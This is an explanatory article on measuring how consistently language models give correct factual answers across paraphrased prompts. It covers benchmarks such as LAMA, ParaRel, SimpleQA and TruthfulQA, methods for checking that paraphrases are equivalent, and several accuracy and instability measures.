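# Testing whether language models stay factual across prompts and subject areas

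## What is tested when factuality is treated as robustness

A language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. People use these models to look up facts, and the answer can depend on how they phrase the request. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about the painter Anne Redpath, who died in Edinburgh. The model correctly completes "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh, but it completes "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London and "Anne Redpath expired at" with Southampton.

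All three prompts are paraphrases, which ask for the same fact in different words. A fact here means a proposition with a checkable correct answer. The model would pass a test that used the "passed away" prompt but fail one that used either of the others. Researchers who treat factuality as a kind of robustness therefore ask the same question in many ways and count how often the answer stays correct. They also look for whole subjects on which a generally accurate model does badly.

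### Factuality, faithfulness and honesty

Factuality is agreement between a model's statements and the world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) applies a strict standard under which a claim must be literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false regardless of what astrologers believe.

Faithfulness, or grounding, is agreement with a text that the user supplies. A faithful answer can still be false, as when a model accurately summarises a mistaken news article. Two models can also be close in faithfulness but far apart in factual accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) scores models separately on several kinds of factual task. According to the figures in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus were 7.5 points apart on grounding (69.6% and 62.1%) but 25 points apart when they answered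 from memory (55.8% and 30.6%). Claude models decline many of the questions that must be answered from memory, which probably accounts for part of the 25-point gap.

A model is honest when what it states matches what it internally represents as true. A model that repeats a falsehood it absorbed in training is therefore wrong but not dishonest. Testing factuality requires only the model's answer and a reliable source, while testing honesty also requires evidence of what the model has stored, which is much harder to get. Lin and colleagues noted in 2021 that research into models' inner workings offered no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it might give under different prompting. Varying the prompt provides some evidence, because a correct answer to one paraphrase suggests that the model has stored the information even if it answers another incorrectly.

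### How models produce answers

In a closed-book test, the model answers from its parametric knowledge, the information it can produce from its trained weights without search or supplied documents. Search changes the task considerably. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that models with tools scored nearly perfectly on 1,000 short questions, while the best closed-book model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.3%. Retrieval does not remove sensitivity to wording. Hagström and colleagues tested Atlas, a small model that retrieves Wikipedia passages before it answers. Its answers to two paraphrases agreed 74% of the time with retrieval and 60% without, although its developers had not adapted it to work without retrieval.

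The decoding method can also change the answer. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. Under sampling, the same prompt can produce Edinburgh on one run and London on the next. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses deterministic decoding, so that a changed answer can be attributed to the changed prompt.

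Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures how much its answers vary under a single wording, while a paraphrase test with greedy decoding measures how much they vary between wordings. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question 100 times at temperature 1 and found that answers recurring more often were more likely to be right.

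### SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and the three grades

Many later experiments reuse two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. One is SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers matched. To make the benchmark hard, annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and o1-preview 42.7%. The team estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed.

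Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA was also highly repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection of 1,000 questions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on it and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Lin and colleagues wrote them to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false statements that models are likely to produce because people often write them. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest GPT-3 model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

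In both projects, the writers kept many questions because a particular model had failed them as originally worded. This selection alone would produce some improvement on paraphrased questions for that model and its close relatives.

SimpleQA's graders use three labels. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, as when the model says it does not know. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reply "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is marked incorrect because the reference answer is Weghorst alone.

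An LLM judge, a language model that compares each reply with the reference answer, usually assigns the grade. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on two. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Many of the difficulties came from approximate numbers and half-refusals. The original judge had marked 8,333 UN volunteers as incorrect where the reference was 8,282, so the team added an acceptable range to such reference answers. In robustness tests, inconsistent grading can make a stable answer look unstable.

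Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, gives no credit when a model declines to answer. TruthfulQA's original scoring, however, counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model could score 100% by giving that answer every time. Lin and colleagues therefore also report informativeness. The best model's answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time. Faghih and colleagues apply the three SimpleQA-style grades to random subsets of both benchmarks, so their TruthfulQA figures measure something different from the original 58%.

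How often a model declines to answer can depend on the prompt. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% when given only the question. Epoch AI compared nine candidate instructions on 12 models, then in August 2026 began appending one that discourages abstention and retired its earlier scores.

### One prompt, the average and the worst case

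The difference between an ordinary benchmark and a robustness test is easy to state formally. For a fact *f*, let *P(f)* be a set of equivalent prompts: prompts that ask for the same information and have the same correct answer. (Deciding which prompts belong in the set is a problem of its own.) Let *c(p)* be 1 if the model answers prompt *p* correctly, and 0 if the answer is incorrect or not attempted. The score for the fact is then:

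- in an ordinary benchmark, *c(p₀)*, where *p₀* is the one prompt in the benchmark;
- in an average-case test, the mean of *c(p)* over *P(f)*;
- in a worst-case test, the minimum of *c(p)* over *P(f)*.

The model's score is the average over all facts. For Anne Redpath's place of death, the ordinary score is 1 or 0 depending on which prompt the benchmark uses, the average across prompts is one third, and the minimum is 0. Averaging the minimum over all facts gives strict accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording tested. Averaging the maximum gives best-case accuracy, the share it answers correctly under at least one wording.

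Two models with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose one model answers half of all facts correctly under every wording and the other half under none, while a second model answers every fact correctly under exactly half of its wordings. Both have an average-case accuracy of 50%, but the first has a strict accuracy of 50% and the second has a strict accuracy of zero.

A drawback of the minimum is that it depends on how many wordings the researcher tries, since adding a wording can lower it but never raise it. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would get all of two wordings right about 90% of the time and all of ten about 60% of the time. Strict accuracy over two wordings is therefore a different quantity from strict accuracy over ten, and neither guarantees correct answers to untried wordings.

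A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) measures consistency as the share of pairs of wordings to which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. A trivial program included as a baseline, which always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question, is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate, so a robustness test of factuality has to measure both consistency and accuracy.

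### From LAMA to MyriadLAMA

This line of work began with fill-in-the-blank tests. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA probe to measure how many facts a model had picked up in training. The probe's largest part covers 41 relations, such as "capital of", and has one template per relation with a gap for the model to fill, for instance "iPod Touch is produced by ___". BERT-large, a leading model of the time, ranked the correct word first for 32.3% of these facts. The paper describes this result as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge, because other templates would sometimes work better.

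Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound. They collected new templates from Wikipedia sentences and made others by translating existing templates into German and back. The smaller BERT-base completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel, but it correctly completed "___ released the DirectX" with Microsoft. Combining several templates raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. Accuracy was about 50% if a fact counted as known whenever at least one template worked.

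Not all of these templates were paraphrases. Replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" improved accuracy on religion by 60 points, but the two phrases do not mean the same thing. The study shows that a better prompt can extract more facts, but not how consistent a model's answers are when the meaning stays fixed.

ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar and colleagues built in 2021, tests whether a model gives the same answer when a query is reworded. It has 328 patterns for 38 relations, and experts checked that the patterns for each relation were paraphrases. The model chose only among plausible answers, such as cities for a birthplace, which made the task easier. Even so, BERT-large was 48.1% accurate with LAMA's original wording and 61.1% consistent across pairs of wordings, and it answered only 29.5% of facts correctly under all of them. Newer and larger models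 did better, but they still answered fewer facts correctly under every wording than under a single one. On a cleaned version of ParaRel, Hagström and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023, 71% consistency, and 43% of facts correct under every wording.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, used far more prompts. They wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations and had GPT-4 rephrase each one 19 times, then reviewers filtered the results. Combining the 4,100 templates with alternative names for people and places gives about 6.5 million prompts, which make up the MyriadLAMA dataset. Their evaluation method, BELIEF, picks a random prompt for each fact and computes the accuracy, repeating this 50,000 times to measure how much accuracy varies. For Llama2-7B without worked examples in the prompt, mean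 accuracy was 34%, and the highest and lowest scores were 26 points apart. BELIEF also measures consistency and how far a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

For Llama3-8B, also without worked examples, average accuracy over all templates was 34%. Choosing the best template for each relation gave 71%, and counting a fact as known if any prompt for it succeeded gave 88%. Some of the gap between 34% and 88% reflects formatting failures rather than instability under paraphrase. The model often ignored the required format, and only 16% of its replies were the single word the prompt requested. When Zhao and colleagues added four worked examples in the same template, the average rose to 73%, while the any-prompt figure barely changed, at 86%. The any-prompt figure may also be too high, since with some 260 prompts per fact a model has many chances to guess correctly.

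### Wording, prompting style and subject area

Most of these early tests changed little besides the wording. Later researchers have also varied the prompting style by asking for a longer answer, describing the person asking, stating an assumption, or switching to another language. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports that a model can answer "When was Einstein born?" correctly and then give a different date when it writes about Einstein's life. The correct date is the same in both cases, but the longer request also requires the model to produce other facts and decide what to include. A failure on the longer request is closer to what users encounter in practice, but its cause is harder to isolate than that of a failure on a paraphrase.

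Changing the subject area differs from rewording a prompt because the facts themselves change. In LAMA, BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations with one answer per subject and one subject per answer, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where both sides can have several matches. The worst case across subjects is the lowest average accuracy on any subject, whereas a paraphrase test takes the lowest score on any wording of one fact. A low score on a subject may only mean that its facts are rarer in the training text or its questions are harder, so researchers still have to find the cause.

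## When two prompts ask the same question

A mistake in a robustness test can look like a mistake by the model. If a researcher rewords a question in a way that changes the correct answer, a model that answers both versions correctly will seem inconsistent. Results in this field therefore depend on how researchers decide that two prompts are equivalent.

Two prompts are equivalent if each entails the other and the correct answer stays the same. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For questions, mutual entailment means that any complete answer to one is also a complete answer to the other. In principle this guarantees the same answer, but checking the answer separately is still useful because answers are easier to compare than meanings. A matching answer is not enough to make two prompts equivalent, since different problems can share an answer, as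 24 = 2*p* and 36 = 3*p* do with *p* = 12.

### Why similarity is not enough

A common way to compare two texts is to measure their semantic similarity. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how close the lists are. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, give a simple example of what this measure misses. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and the same question with 24 = 3p look almost identical, but the answers are 12 and 8. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" looks much less like the original, but its answer is still 12. Similarly, changing 2010 to 2011 in a question about who won an award barely affects the similarity score but usually changes the answer.

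Entailment in one direction is also too weak. "She received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" entails "She received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award", but the question "Who received the award?" has many correct answers if it leaves out the year. *BALAR* (2026) uses a one-way rule to compare a model's answer with a reference answer, accepting the pair if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That is reasonable for open-ended answers that may leave out minor details, but for prompts it would accept the question without the year as equivalent to the question with it.

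### How Faghih and colleagues filter paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues built the paraphrase sets for their July 2026 study in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each benchmark question several times. Each request includes either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.
2. A program removes near-copies. It divides the number of words the two versions share by the length of the shorter one, and keeps the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8.
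3. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as an LLM judge, decides whether the two questions are interchangeable, with the same assumptions and no added or missing conditions.
4. A smaller model trained to recognise entailment checks the pair in both directions, with a threshold of 0.75. The paraphrase must pass both ways.

The word-overlap step is meant to make the paraphrases varied and does little to ensure that they ask the same question. It would remove the 24 = 3p question, which shares about 90% of its words with the original, but a freer rewording with the same wrong number would pass. Only the last two steps could catch that error. In the third step, the model judges paraphrases it wrote itself, so it may overlook its own mistakes. A follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), still uses GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases but uses GPT-5 and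 GPT-5.4-mini to judge them.

To check the July filter, five annotators read about 1,250 pairs and decided whether both questions "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the filter on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school word problems). Word problems contain more quantities and conditions that a paraphrase can get wrong, which may explain GSM8K's lower figure. Requiring a second LLM judge to agree raised that figure to about 97.7%. In the October study, annotators agreed with the new judges on 96.9–98.0% of 1,072 pairs from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

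### The five criteria in SECA

SECA is a method that searches for rewordings that make a model fail. Its equivalence check is a single LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with an explicit list of criteria. The judge accepts a new question only if all five hold:

- each question entails the other;
- the new question adds no information beyond the original question and its answer options;
- it leaves out no essential information;
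- it preserves the original meaning;
- it has the same correct answer.

Mutual entailment already requires most of this list, since an added condition breaks entailment in one direction and a missing condition breaks it in the other. SECA differs from Faghih and colleagues' filter mainly by explicitly checking the answer. It gives its judge the correct answer, while their filter gives its judge only the two questions.

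SECA is also looser because it uses multiple-choice questions, so a rewording may borrow information from the options. One series of candidate prompts begins with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The last version drops "wild" and adds "historical". With four options, the correct answer is probably unchanged, but a strict judge should reject this pair in a test with free-form answers.

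The explicit list did not make SECA's judge strict. Of the pairs it accepted, one human annotator considered 77% equivalent and another 68%. It did not reject any pair that either annotator accepted, so all its errors were too lenient. The sample may have been as small as 52 pairs, which would make these percentages imprecise. Liang and colleagues also report an equivalence error of nearly zero for their final prompts, but they measured it with the same judge that filtered those prompts, so it doesn't account for the judge's own mistakes.

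Error rates also depend on how much the paraphrases vary the original wording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several paraphrase generators on TruthfulQA, measuring how varied their paraphrases were and how often an LLM judge found them equivalent to the original. The judge found 98.7% of Qwen3-8B's paraphrases equivalent, but their diversity score was only 0.48 because many were close to copies. A small model that the team had trained to write paraphrases that cause errors scored 0.93 for diversity and 87% for equivalence. Human annotators who read 500 of its pairs rated 83% equivalent. These figures describe the model's raw output, and the team counts a failure only if the judge has accepted the paraphrase. High diversity does not always reduce equivalence this much, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.88 for diversity and 96.4% for equivalence without special training.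 *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also adds a strict equivalence check after generation, because raw paraphrases sometimes change the meaning.

### What a few bad paraphrases do to the results

Suppose that a share *e* of the accepted paraphrases are not really equivalent to the original, and that these errors are independent. A set of *n* paraphrases then contains at least one bad one with probability

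1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The human checks on the July filter suggest that *e* is between about 2% and 8%. The probability then ranges from 10% to 34% for a set of five, and from 18% to 57% for a set of ten.

Bad paraphrases affect worst-case figures much more than averages. In an average over five paraphrases, one bad paraphrase affects only a fifth of the score for that fact, so if 2–8% of paraphrases are bad, average accuracy can move by at most 2–8 points. Strict accuracy requires every answer in the set to be correct, so one bad paraphrase can turn a pass into a failure, and the same error rate could lower strict accuracy by as much as 10–34 points. Bad paraphrases can also inflate best-case accuracy by giving away part of the answer, which can lead a model to answer correctly when it otherwise would not.

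The range of 10–34% is an upper bound on false failures, meaning questions that a model fails only because a paraphrase was bad. Many bad paraphrases leave the correct answer unchanged, for instance by dropping a detail that wasn't needed to identify it. On SimpleQA, with an error rate of 3.1%, about 15% of five-paraphrase sets would contain a bad paraphrase. If only half of the bad paraphrases changed the answer, about 7.5% of sets would contain one that did. Some models would also have failed on a good paraphrase in the same set. Errors probably cluster too, because a confusing question tends to produce several bad paraphrases, so fewer sets contain any. The bound assumes that the annotators' error rate is right, and a filter as lenient as SECA's would have a much higher error rate.

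False failures make up a larger share of all failures when the model is more accurate. Suppose 1.5% of paraphrases change the correct answer. If a model fails on 2% of the remaining paraphrases, about 43% of its observed failures are false. If it fails on 20% of the remaining paraphrases, about 7% are false.

The stricter filtering of GSM8K paraphrases gives some support for this. Faghih and colleagues measured how often the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, this rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell only to 2.2%. The team's overall findings survive stricter filtering, as it concludes, but for the most accurate models a substantial part of the measured instability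 may come from the paraphrases.

### Hard cases

Reversing a question changes its answer. "Where did Anne Redpath die?" has one answer, Edinburgh, while "Who died in Edinburgh?" has many. Even when each question has only one answer, the answers differ. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" is Paris, and the answer to "Which country has Paris as its capital?" is France. A model that can answer only one of these may have a problem with recall, but the pair does not belong in a paraphrase test.

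Translating a question should not change its answer. If someone asks in French where Anne Redpath died, the grader only has to accept "Édimbourg" as well as "Edinburgh". Some words look the same in two languages but differ in meaning, such as the German "Billion", which means a million million. Other questions, such as what number to dial for an ambulance, depend on the country. If the question doesn't name one, a model might reasonably guess it from the language. Naming the country in every version solves this.

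A question that uses an ambiguous name may have no single correct answer. The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi if the question is about the country and Atlanta if it is about the US state. Two wordings that both leave this open are equivalent, but a model could answer Tbilisi to one and Atlanta to the other, and both answers would be defensible. If only one wording specifies the state, the two are no longer equivalent. Test writers should specify the meaning in every wording or leave such questions out.

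Paraphrases of a question with a false premise can be equivalent as long as they all keep the premise. Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, so the correct response to any wording of "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" is that he did not win a second. Two questions are not equivalent if only one of them contains the false premise. TruthfulQA's question about what happens if you smash a mirror is neutral, whereas "How many years of bad luck do you get for smashing a mirror?" assumes the superstition is true. The facts about mirrors are the same in both cases, but a good answer to the second question has to reject the assumption. The pair is still useful for testing whether a model goes along with a false belief.

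When a prompt describes the person asking, the correct answer usually stays the same. Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh whether the asker is a nine-year-old or an art historian. A strict judge might reject the longer prompt because it adds information, so researchers need to apply the entailment test to the question alone. They also need to check that the description doesn't change the answer. For example, the safe daily amount of caffeine is lower if the asker is pregnant.

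A request for an essay on Einstein's life is not equivalent to "When was Einstein born?", because a good essay could leave out his birth date. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) requires paraphrases to have the "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions", which also excludes the essay request. Researchers can still check any birth date the essay gives against the same correct answer, but omitting it should not count as an error unless the prompt specifically asked for it.

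### Are any two wordings really equivalent?

One objection is that no two wordings are exactly equivalent in use. "Passed away" is gentler than "died", and "expired" sounds like a hospital record. People choose words that suit their situation, and a listener can infer from the wording what kind of reply they want. A model trained on human writing could reasonably do the same, so a different reply to a different wording is not necessarily a fault.

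However, a test of factuality only requires the different wordings to have the same correct answer. A gentler question may deserve a gentler or longer reply, but the place of death is still Edinburgh, so a model that says London is wrong.

This works less well when rewording a question also changes how precise the answer should be. The answer to "In which city did Anne Redpath die?" is Edinburgh, but "Where did Anne Redpath die?" could also be answered with "Scotland", which is true but which a grader expecting a city would not mark correct. Mutual entailment rules out this pair, although an LLM judge could easily miss the difference.

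A paraphrased question may also keep the same answer but be worded in a way no one would use. Yu and colleagues suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language to their paraphrase generator, and people might misread some of the resulting questions too. In their October study, Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that even their milder paraphrases are not a sample of how real users write. Wrong answers to convoluted but equivalent questions are still errors, though the failure rate on such questions is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer.

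## Accuracy under one wording and correctness under all

Researchers can ask a model each question in several equivalent wordings and count how many questions it gets right, or how often its answers change. Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because rewording may make the model lose some correct answers and gain the same number on other questions.

### Five kinds of accuracy

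In their July 2026 study, Faghih and colleagues calculate five kinds of accuracy from the same answers. Original accuracy counts only answers to the benchmark's own wording, and average accuracy is the mean over all wordings. Best-case accuracy requires a correct answer under at least one wording, while strict accuracy requires a correct answer under every wording. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions for which "correct" is the most common grade across the wordings.

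Suppose a model answers four questions in five wordings each, counting the original as one of the five, and never declines to answer.

| Question | Original wording | Correct wordings | Majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 5 of 5 | correct |
| 2 | correct | 2 of 5 | incorrect |
| 3 | incorrect | 4 of 5 | correct |
| 4 | incorrect | 0 of 5 | incorrect |

Original accuracy is 50%, with questions 1 and 2 counted as correct. Majority-vote accuracy is also 50%, but with questions 1 and 3 counted as correct. Average accuracy is 55%, since 11 of the 20 answers are correct. Best-case accuracy is 75%, because every question except question 4 is answered correctly at least once. Strict accuracy is 25%, because only question 1 is answered correctly every time.

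An ordinary benchmark would report only the original accuracy. It would score question 2, which the model usually gets wrong, the same as question 1, and give no credit for question 3, which the model usually gets right.

### Measures of instability

The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the majority grade. In the example it is 50%, because the two grades differ on questions 2 and 3.

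Two flip rates measure how often answers change in each direction. The first is the share of originally correct questions that the model gets wrong by majority vote, and the second is the share of the remaining questions that it gets right by majority vote. Both are 50% in the example, since one of the two correct answers becomes wrong and one of the two missed questions becomes correct.

Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that receive more than one grade across the wordings. This share is also 50% in the example, but it is usually higher than the mismatch rate because a single differing grade is enough for a question to count. If the model had failed question 1 under one paraphrase, the majority grade would still match the original, but this share would rise to 75%. Testing more wordings can raise this share but cannot lower it.

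Another measure, the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of a question receive different grades, depends less on the number of wordings. If a share *pₗ* of the wordings receives grade *l*, this chance is 1 − Σ*pₗ*². It is 0.48 for question 2, 0.32 for question 3 and zero for the other two, so the average is 0.20.

Yu and colleagues use a worst-case error rate. They take the questions a model first answers correctly and calculate the share it gets wrong under at least one of five paraphrases. With the four paraphrases in the example, the rate is 50%, because the model gets question 2 wrong at least once but never question 1. The rate excludes question 3, which the model first got wrong, so it cannot show that rewording sometimes helps.

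### How opposite flips cancel

Let *l* be the share of all questions that change from correct to not correct, and let *g* be the share that change the other way. Then:

- the change in accuracy is *g* − *l*;
- the share of questions that flip is *g* + *l*.

In the example, *g* and *l* are both 25%, so accuracy does not change even though half the questions flip.

Two accuracy scores therefore show only the difference between gains and losses. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) makes this point about models that revise their own answers. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4's score on 200 problems fell from 191 to 183 after a round of revision. Without the individual answers, we can't tell whether the model made eight correct answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 correct answers wrong and fixed all nine that had been wrong before.

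Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can have the same effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed model that got the same score as the original on 198 questions, although 34 answers had changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. This was the most extreme of 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, but some answers had changed in 128 of them.

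### Results for 13 models

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, all with greedy decoding. The most capable was GPT-4.1, which was already old in July 2026. They used random subsets of SimpleQA (1,129 questions), TruthfulQA (511) and the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152), with several filtered paraphrases of each question.

Average and majority-vote accuracy usually stayed within 5 points of original accuracy. On the two factual benchmarks, neither differed from it by more than 4.2 points for any model. Mismatch rates were much higher than these differences, averaging about 14% on SimpleQA and 16% on TruthfulQA, and reaching 23.1% for one model on TruthfulQA. In mathematics, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was only 3.1% on GSM8K and 4.9% on MATH-500, although the paper gives two different strict accuracies for it on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%.

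The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the factual benchmarks were:

| Measure | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | GPT-4o, SimpleQA | GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | GPT-4o, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3% | 19.8% | 76.3% | 56.6% |
| Average accuracy | 37.4% | 17.4% | 73.7% | 55.8% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 38.4% | 16.3% | 75.1% | 56.3% |
| Best-case accuracy | 49.2% | 31.0% | 85.7% | 72.2% |
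| Strict accuracy | 25.0% | 7.6% | 58.5% | 40.2% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| Questions with more than one grade | 29.7% | 33.8% | 21.0% | 28.3% |
| Originally correct questions lost | 11.3% | 31.9% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Other questions gained | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.5% | 14.0% |

GPT-4.1's percentages on SimpleQA imply that it answered 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording. By majority vote, it lost 45 of these and gained 46 others, so its score rose by one question. A single newly correct answer would have produced the same two accuracies, 38.3% and 38.4%.

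Strict and best-case accuracy are much further apart. GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly under at least one paraphrase (best-case accuracy), but only 25.0% under all of them (strict accuracy). GPT-4o was less reliable. At least 62% of its originally correct answers failed under one or more paraphrases, compared with at least 35% for GPT-4.1.

The strict and best-case results appear to cover only the paraphrases, although the paper's formal definition includes the original wording. GPT-4.1 answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 20.4% of the questions it had originally missed. Adding these to the questions it originally answered correctly gives a best-case accuracy of 50.9%, slightly above the reported 49.2%. The share of questions that received more than one grade is less certain. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, it is 29.7% in the main results, but the appendix's separate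 rates for originally correct questions and all others combine to about 39%.

Users also can't reach best-case accuracy by rewording their questions, because they would have to know the correct answer already to pick it out. They could take a majority vote without knowing the answer, but this barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy. Faghih and colleagues use best-case accuracy to estimate how much a model has stored, which assumes that a single correct answer is good evidence of knowledge.

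The gap between strict and best-case accuracy tends to be widest for models with moderate accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong has little room to vary.

Models may fail on paraphrases because they have memorised benchmark questions in their original wording. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain everything, because models also answer some questions correctly only after the wording changes. However, memorisation could still have an effect even if these gains balance the losses. SimpleQA's writers selected questions in a way that should produce some gains for GPT models anyway, and those gains could offset losses caused by memorisation.

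### Mismatches that are not changes in correctness

On the factual benchmarks, the mismatch rate compares three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. It therefore counts a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" the same as a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, had 0% accuracy on SimpleQA both in the original wording and by majority vote, but a mismatch rate of 9.13%. It gave wrong answers to 9.7% of the questions in the original wording and only 1.6% by majority vote, and declined the rest in both cases. All its mismatches were between wrong answers and refusals.

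The same problem affects the stronger models. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate of 13.9% on SimpleQA corresponds to 145 questions, of which 91 changed between correct and not correct. GPT-4o's rate of 19.1% corresponds to 200 questions, of which only 96 changed in this way. These changes affected 8.8% of all questions for GPT-4.1 and 9.2% for GPT-4o, so the two models are much closer than their mismatch rates suggest. But GPT-4o had only about half as many correct answers to lose, and it lost a much larger share of them.

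Qwen-3 1.7B has the highest mismatch rate on TruthfulQA, 23.1%. Its original and majority-vote accuracies are both 16.9% because the answers that became correct were offset by those that became incorrect. Its flip rates imply that about 11% of questions changed in correctness, so roughly half of the mismatches were between wrong answers and refusals.

A change from a wrong answer to a refusal is a change in how readily the model answers, though it still matters because a refusal doesn't misinform the user. By majority vote, GPT-4o's correct answers on SimpleQA fell by 3.4 points, its wrong answers fell by 6.3 points, and its refusals rose from 55.8% to 65.6%. It got 47% of the questions it attempted right, up from 45%. Counting only correct answers therefore makes GPT-4o look less factual under paraphrase, when it mainly declined more often.

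Refusal rates also depend on the instructions. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o declined only 1.0% of SimpleQA questions and answered 38.2% correctly, about twice its original accuracy in the 2026 study. The prompt probably explains most of the difference, though the model version and the choice of questions may explain some of it. A prompt that encourages a model to admit uncertainty leaves more questions on the border between answering and declining, where a small change of wording could change whether the model answers.

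Comparing grades can also hide instability. London and Southampton are both wrong answers to the question of where Anne Redpath died, so a model that switched between them would show no mismatch. GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate on SimpleQA was only 6.9%, but 80% of its original answers were wrong, and some of those wrong answers may have changed with the wording. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B had even lower rates, 2.6% and 1.8%, because they declined more than 95% of the questions.

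### Model size and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. A model in reasoning mode writes many intermediate steps before it answers. On average across the four benchmarks, larger models were more accurate and had lower mismatch rates, and reasoning improved both measures.

On TruthfulQA, larger models also tended to have lower flip rates, which count only changes in correctness. Without reasoning, the two smallest models lost 27% and 34% of their originally correct answers by majority vote, while the three largest lost 8–11%. Reasoning reduced the mismatch rate at all six sizes. For Qwen-3 8B, the rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0%.

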